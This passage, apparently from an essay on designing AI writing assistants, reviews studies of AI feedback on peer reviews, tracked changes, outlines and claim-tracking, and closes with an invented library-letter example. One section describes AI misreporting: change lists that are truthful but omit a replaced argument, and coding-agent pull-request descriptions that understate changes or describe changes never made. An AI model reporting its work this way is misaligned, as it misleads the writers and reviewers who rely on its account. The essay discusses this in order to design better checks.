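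Of the reviewers who got comments, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers then compared 100 of the updated reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked these 100 from reviewers who had incorporated most of the comments they received, so the 89% figure doesn't describe updated reviews in general.

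The system deleted trivial comments before posting, and a reviewer typically received three or four. By a model's count, reviewers acted on only 17.7% of the comments. Those who updated their reviews acted on a larger share when they had received fewer comments. This may be because short lists are easier to deal with, or because reviewers who received only one or two comments were more careful to begin with.

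A comment can prompt the writer to reconsider. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2 and asked whether they answered the question. The reviewer revised the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

But a comment can also put the AI's words into the text. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered only image classification. The AI suggested asking the authors about other tasks and gave two example questions, which the reviewer copied into the review word for word. If the text should be in the writer's own words, the assistant should probably leave such examples out.

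Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them. In the survey, 78.4% said they had meant to revise their reviews, and 56.9% said they had done so. The second figure is twice the rate in the trial, so the respondents were probably unusually interested in the comments. Experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. One found the suggestions "somewhat redundant", and another attributed not revising to laziness.

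Chen and colleagues found no evidence that the comments reduced reviewers' sense of ownership. When asked whether the AI made them feel less ownership, respondents averaged 3.94 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral. But their answers varied widely, so some may well have felt that the review was less their own.

People can revise a draft more without improving it more. In one of the studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people added about 15 words to their drafts after feedback from an AI with an objective manner and about 7 after feedback from a mildly flattering one, but the study found no difference in the quality of the final texts.

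### An outline for approval

An outline shows the writer the new order before the assistant writes any prose, and it is short enough that the writer will probably read it. One of Hong and colleagues' participants wanted a similar sequence, in which the AI roles would first point out the problems and a single AI would then revise the text.

There is little direct evidence on whether people catch a changed argument more easily in an outline than in a finished text. *TreeWriter* (2026), a study of an AI tool for planning long documents, asked participants whether they could easily get an overview of the document's structure and whether they felt in full control of the edits. A writer could answer yes to both even if the outline they approved had replaced their main reason. A better test would put such a replacement into some of the outlines and count how many writers objected.

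The wording of the outline probably matters a great deal. An outline that reads "Introduction, value to the community, costs, conclusion" would fit either the resident's argument about duty or the value-for-money letter. If each line instead makes a claim, such as "The branch is good value for money", the resident can disagree with that claim.

### Tracked changes

Tracked changes let the writer accept or reject each edit. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (Yin, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote an opinion piece about smartphones with an assistant that could only attach comments or suggest replacements for a phrase or sentence, which the writer then accepted or rejected. For a third of the participants, the assistant waited until they asked for suggestions. For the rest, it made suggestions as they wrote, either instantly or with a visible cursor that moved through the text and typed.

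Participants found that the replacements took less effort than the comments, because a comment made them stop and work out what to do. But some made changes quickly just to get rid of the highlighting, which is close to approving them without reading.

The comments had more influence on the argument. When they arrived early, some participants found useful ideas in them, but others worried about losing their own line of thought. One felt the assistant was "putting words into my mouth". People rated the assistant lower as a partner when its suggestions appeared while they were writing (65 points on average) than when it waited for a request (76). With only 16 people in each group, these scores are rough. Ratings recovered when the assistant had a visible cursor, though some people then felt watched. An assistant that comments on a finished draft avoids most of these problems.

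While designing the tool, Yin et al. asked eight colleagues to act as peer editors on a shared document. The editors mostly left suggestions instead of changing the text, because they wanted to be polite and not intrude on the writer's work. This led the researchers to drop their plan to let the AI edit the text directly.

The assistant in this study couldn't move a paragraph or change the order of an argument, so we can learn little about restructuring from the study. Tracked changes are also a poor way to present restructuring. They usually show a moved sentence as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. If the resident used tracked changes to review the version of the letter that leads with the visitor figure, nearly every change would be a cut or a move. They could check each one and still not notice that "But" now introduces a number as the reply to the budget.

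### Two or three structures

Offering alternative structures lets the writer choose among them instead of only approving one. The closest evidence is Hong and colleagues' pilot, in which three AI roles answered each message at once. Three of the six participants found this hard to manage. One said replying to a single person already took 70–80% of their attention. Another, who was discussing something personal, felt as if they were "being publicly judged" on Facebook.

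Those replies were a question, a suggestion and an objection, so the participants had to deal with all three. Choosing between structures should be easier, because people can ignore the ones they don't like. Still, three complete letters are a lot to compare on a phone. Two outlines would take less reading, especially if the assistant said what each depended on. For the resident, one outline could be based on what the council owes people and the other on how hard the central library is to reach.

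An AI can offer a writer several versions without including the writer's own argument. Three polished letters about value for money, for example, would let the resident choose only the wording.

### A full rewrite with a list of changes

A full rewrite is the quickest option for the writer and the easiest to approve without checking. Röttger and colleagues found that warnings didn't lead writers to correct the AI's text more often. A 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce its exaggeration either. Van Nuenen found that prompts asking for the writer's voice work only partly.

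Writers catch some errors when asked about them. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), people judged AI revisions of their own statements of what they needed. Most saw no problem. When asked whether any important meaning had been lost, one person said the AI had replaced words they meant to keep, and another said it had missed the core of the requirement. A change of argument in a whole letter would probably be harder to spot than a change of meaning in a single requirement.

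A list of changes should help if it includes the important ones. For the value-for-money letter, an assistant could truthfully report that it had corrected the grammar, removed repetition, strengthened the opening and made the tone more formal, without mentioning the new reason for keeping the branch open. The resident might even trust the letter more because it came with a list.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with prose, but there is some evidence from programming, where AI agents describe their changes to the people who review them. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that the meaning of these descriptions generally matched the changes. According to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), only 1.7% were seriously inconsistent with the changes. Some understated how much the agent had changed, and others described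 changes that it never made. Projects took 3.5 times as long to accept changes with seriously inconsistent descriptions.

These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to letters. A programmer can usually see which lines changed and run the program to see what it does, while the resident has no comparable test for an argument. A description can also match most of a change but leave out the part that matters.

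### Checking the claims one by one

An assistant can write a better list by comparing the claims in the two texts rather than the wording. Liao and colleagues used a procedure like this to track claims in computer science papers, and an assistant could adapt it to check its own revision:

1. List the claims in the writer's draft, close to the original wording and at their original strength.
2. Look for each claim in the revision and quote the words that express it. Mark the claim as kept, changed or dropped.
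3. List the claims in the revision, and mark any that the draft doesn't contain as added.
4. Compare the main reason in the two texts.
5. Tell the writer about the differences, starting with the ones that affect the argument most.

Liao and colleagues' tracker started from the authors' claims, so it had no label for added claims. Without the third step, the check would miss the "modest savings" in the value-for-money letter. The fourth step is needed because a revision can keep every claim but turn an example into the main point.

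To see how consistent the tracking was, Liao and colleagues had models judge 762 claims again, using six labels. The original tracker gave the same label 87% of the time on a second run. Two other models agreed with its first run on 81% and 73% of the claims. Most disagreements were about whether a revision had weakened a claim or retracted it.

The simpler label "changed" avoids that problem. The two PhD students who checked GPT-6-astra's rewrites both found that 48 of the 58 claims had changed, though they agreed on only 18 retractions. So people apparently agree more easily that a claim has changed than on what kind of change it is. The assistant should show the writer the old and new wording and let them decide how serious the difference is.

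Dropped claims are harder for a model to spot. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with parts deleted, and asked what was missing. The models did poorly, even though a simple program could solve the task. An assistant should therefore use an ordinary text-comparison tool to check a light edit. That won't be enough for a rewrite, because nearly every sentence differs.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested the harder case with medical consultation notes that they had first corrected against the transcripts. In each test, a model scored a corrected note and a flawed copy of it. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing a fact, where guessing would give 50%.

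Having the model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note, much as in the first two steps above, helped more than rewording the question, which made little difference. One version of this check detected 36.9% of the notes with missing facts and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the good ones. A more cautious version detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both versions therefore missed more than six in ten of the notes with missing facts. The check may work better on a short letter, which has far fewer facts than a medical consultation, but nobody has tested this.

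Both versions failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere. That could easily happen with the library note, which gives the visitor figure three times. If an assistant cut "I'm not going to pretend thats a lot" but kept "only 212 people", a check might count the admission as kept. Listing the figure and the admission as separate claims should make this mistake less likely.

The assistant also has to decide which differences to mention first. Fox and colleagues found that two models hardly agreed on how important a missing detail was until they had written criteria. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) offers possible criteria. It grades claims that omit qualifications by how much repair they need, from none, through adding a detail or an important condition, to recasting or replacing the conclusion. By a similar standard, the assistant would mention the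 "false economy" thesis first and wouldn't list a lost apostrophe.

### The library letter, finished

The invented exchange below shows how an assistant could combine a question, an outline and a short list of changes for the resident.

The assistant could ask who will read the letter, whether the resident has evidence about the flats, or whether they would still want the branch open if only 90 people used it. None of these is really necessary. A letter to the council is a safe guess, the assistant can leave out the flats and say so, and the note already argues that small numbers don't settle the matter. But it doesn't show whether the resident mainly cares about the branch itself or about getting to a library. So the one question worth asking is this:

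> If the council ran a minibus from Marsh Lane to the central library, would that be good enough?

A yes would lead to a letter about transport. Suppose the resident instead types, "no, she didnt go for the books, she went because somebody there knew her. you cant put that on a minibus". The assistant now knows what the letter is about, and has two good sentences that it didn't have to write. It returns an outline:

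> 1. The council wants to shut Marsh Lane in April. Please keep it open. (I added the request, because your note doesn't say what you want.)
> 2. It's not a shop. The council can owe something to people even when there are only a few of them.
> 3. Your mum's Tuesdays, the radiator and Jean go here.
> 4. 212 people isn't a lot, and there's no money.
> 5. The central library is two buses away, and a minibus wouldn't fix it.
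> 6. Your mum got company from the branch, and the central library can't replace that. (This point is my suggestion, not something you said.)
>
> I'd leave out the flats, because you don't give any evidence of a deal. Is this the argument you want to make?

The suggestion is a synthesis that fits what the resident has written, but "company" is the assistant's word. Because the assistant has labelled the suggestion, the resident can easily refuse it, and does: "yes but not company, mum would have hated that". The resident's answer about the minibus already makes the point, so the assistant drops the line and writes the letter.

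> The council wants to shut the library on Marsh Lane in April. Please keep it open. It's not a shop, is it? You still owe it to people, even if there are only a few of them. My mum went every Tuesday after Dad died. She didn't even borrow much, she just sat by the radiator and did the crossword, and Jean on the desk knew her name. The council says only 212 people a week use it, and I'm not going to pretend that's a lot. And I know there's no money, I've seen the budget, I'm not stupid. But where do they go? The central one is two buses. Mum couldn't have done that. And a minibus wouldn't fix it, because she didn't go for the books, she went because somebody there knew her.

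Before returning the letter, the assistant checks its claims against the note and the resident's reply.

| Claim | Strength in the resident's words | In the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The council wants to close the branch in April | A plan, not yet a fact | Kept |
| The mother went every Tuesday, and Jean knew her name | Definite, about one woman | Kept, but now an example of the duty |
| 212 people a week isn't a lot | An admission | Kept |
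| There is no money | An admission | Kept |
| A library isn't a shop | Definite | Kept, moved to the top |
| The council can owe a service to a few people | Definite, with no reason given | Kept, now the main point |
| 212 is still 212 people | A fallback | Dropped |
| The mother couldn't have managed two buses | Definite, about one woman | Kept |
| The closure may have something to do with the flats | A hint | Dropped |
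| A minibus wouldn't replace the branch | Definite, from the reply | Added at the resident's word |
| The council should keep the branch open | Implied | Added as a request |

The resident doesn't need to see the whole table. The assistant can send the letter with a note about the changes that matter:

> I moved your point about what the council owes people to the start, so your mum's Tuesdays are now an example of it. I added "Please keep it open" and used what you said about the minibus. I cut the line about the flats and "212 is still 212 people". I kept "I'm not stupid", but you may want to take it out before you send this.

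The resident had to write two short replies and read an outline, which was more work than accepting the value-for-money letter. But they saw the argument before signing it and can explain every sentence if a councillor asks.
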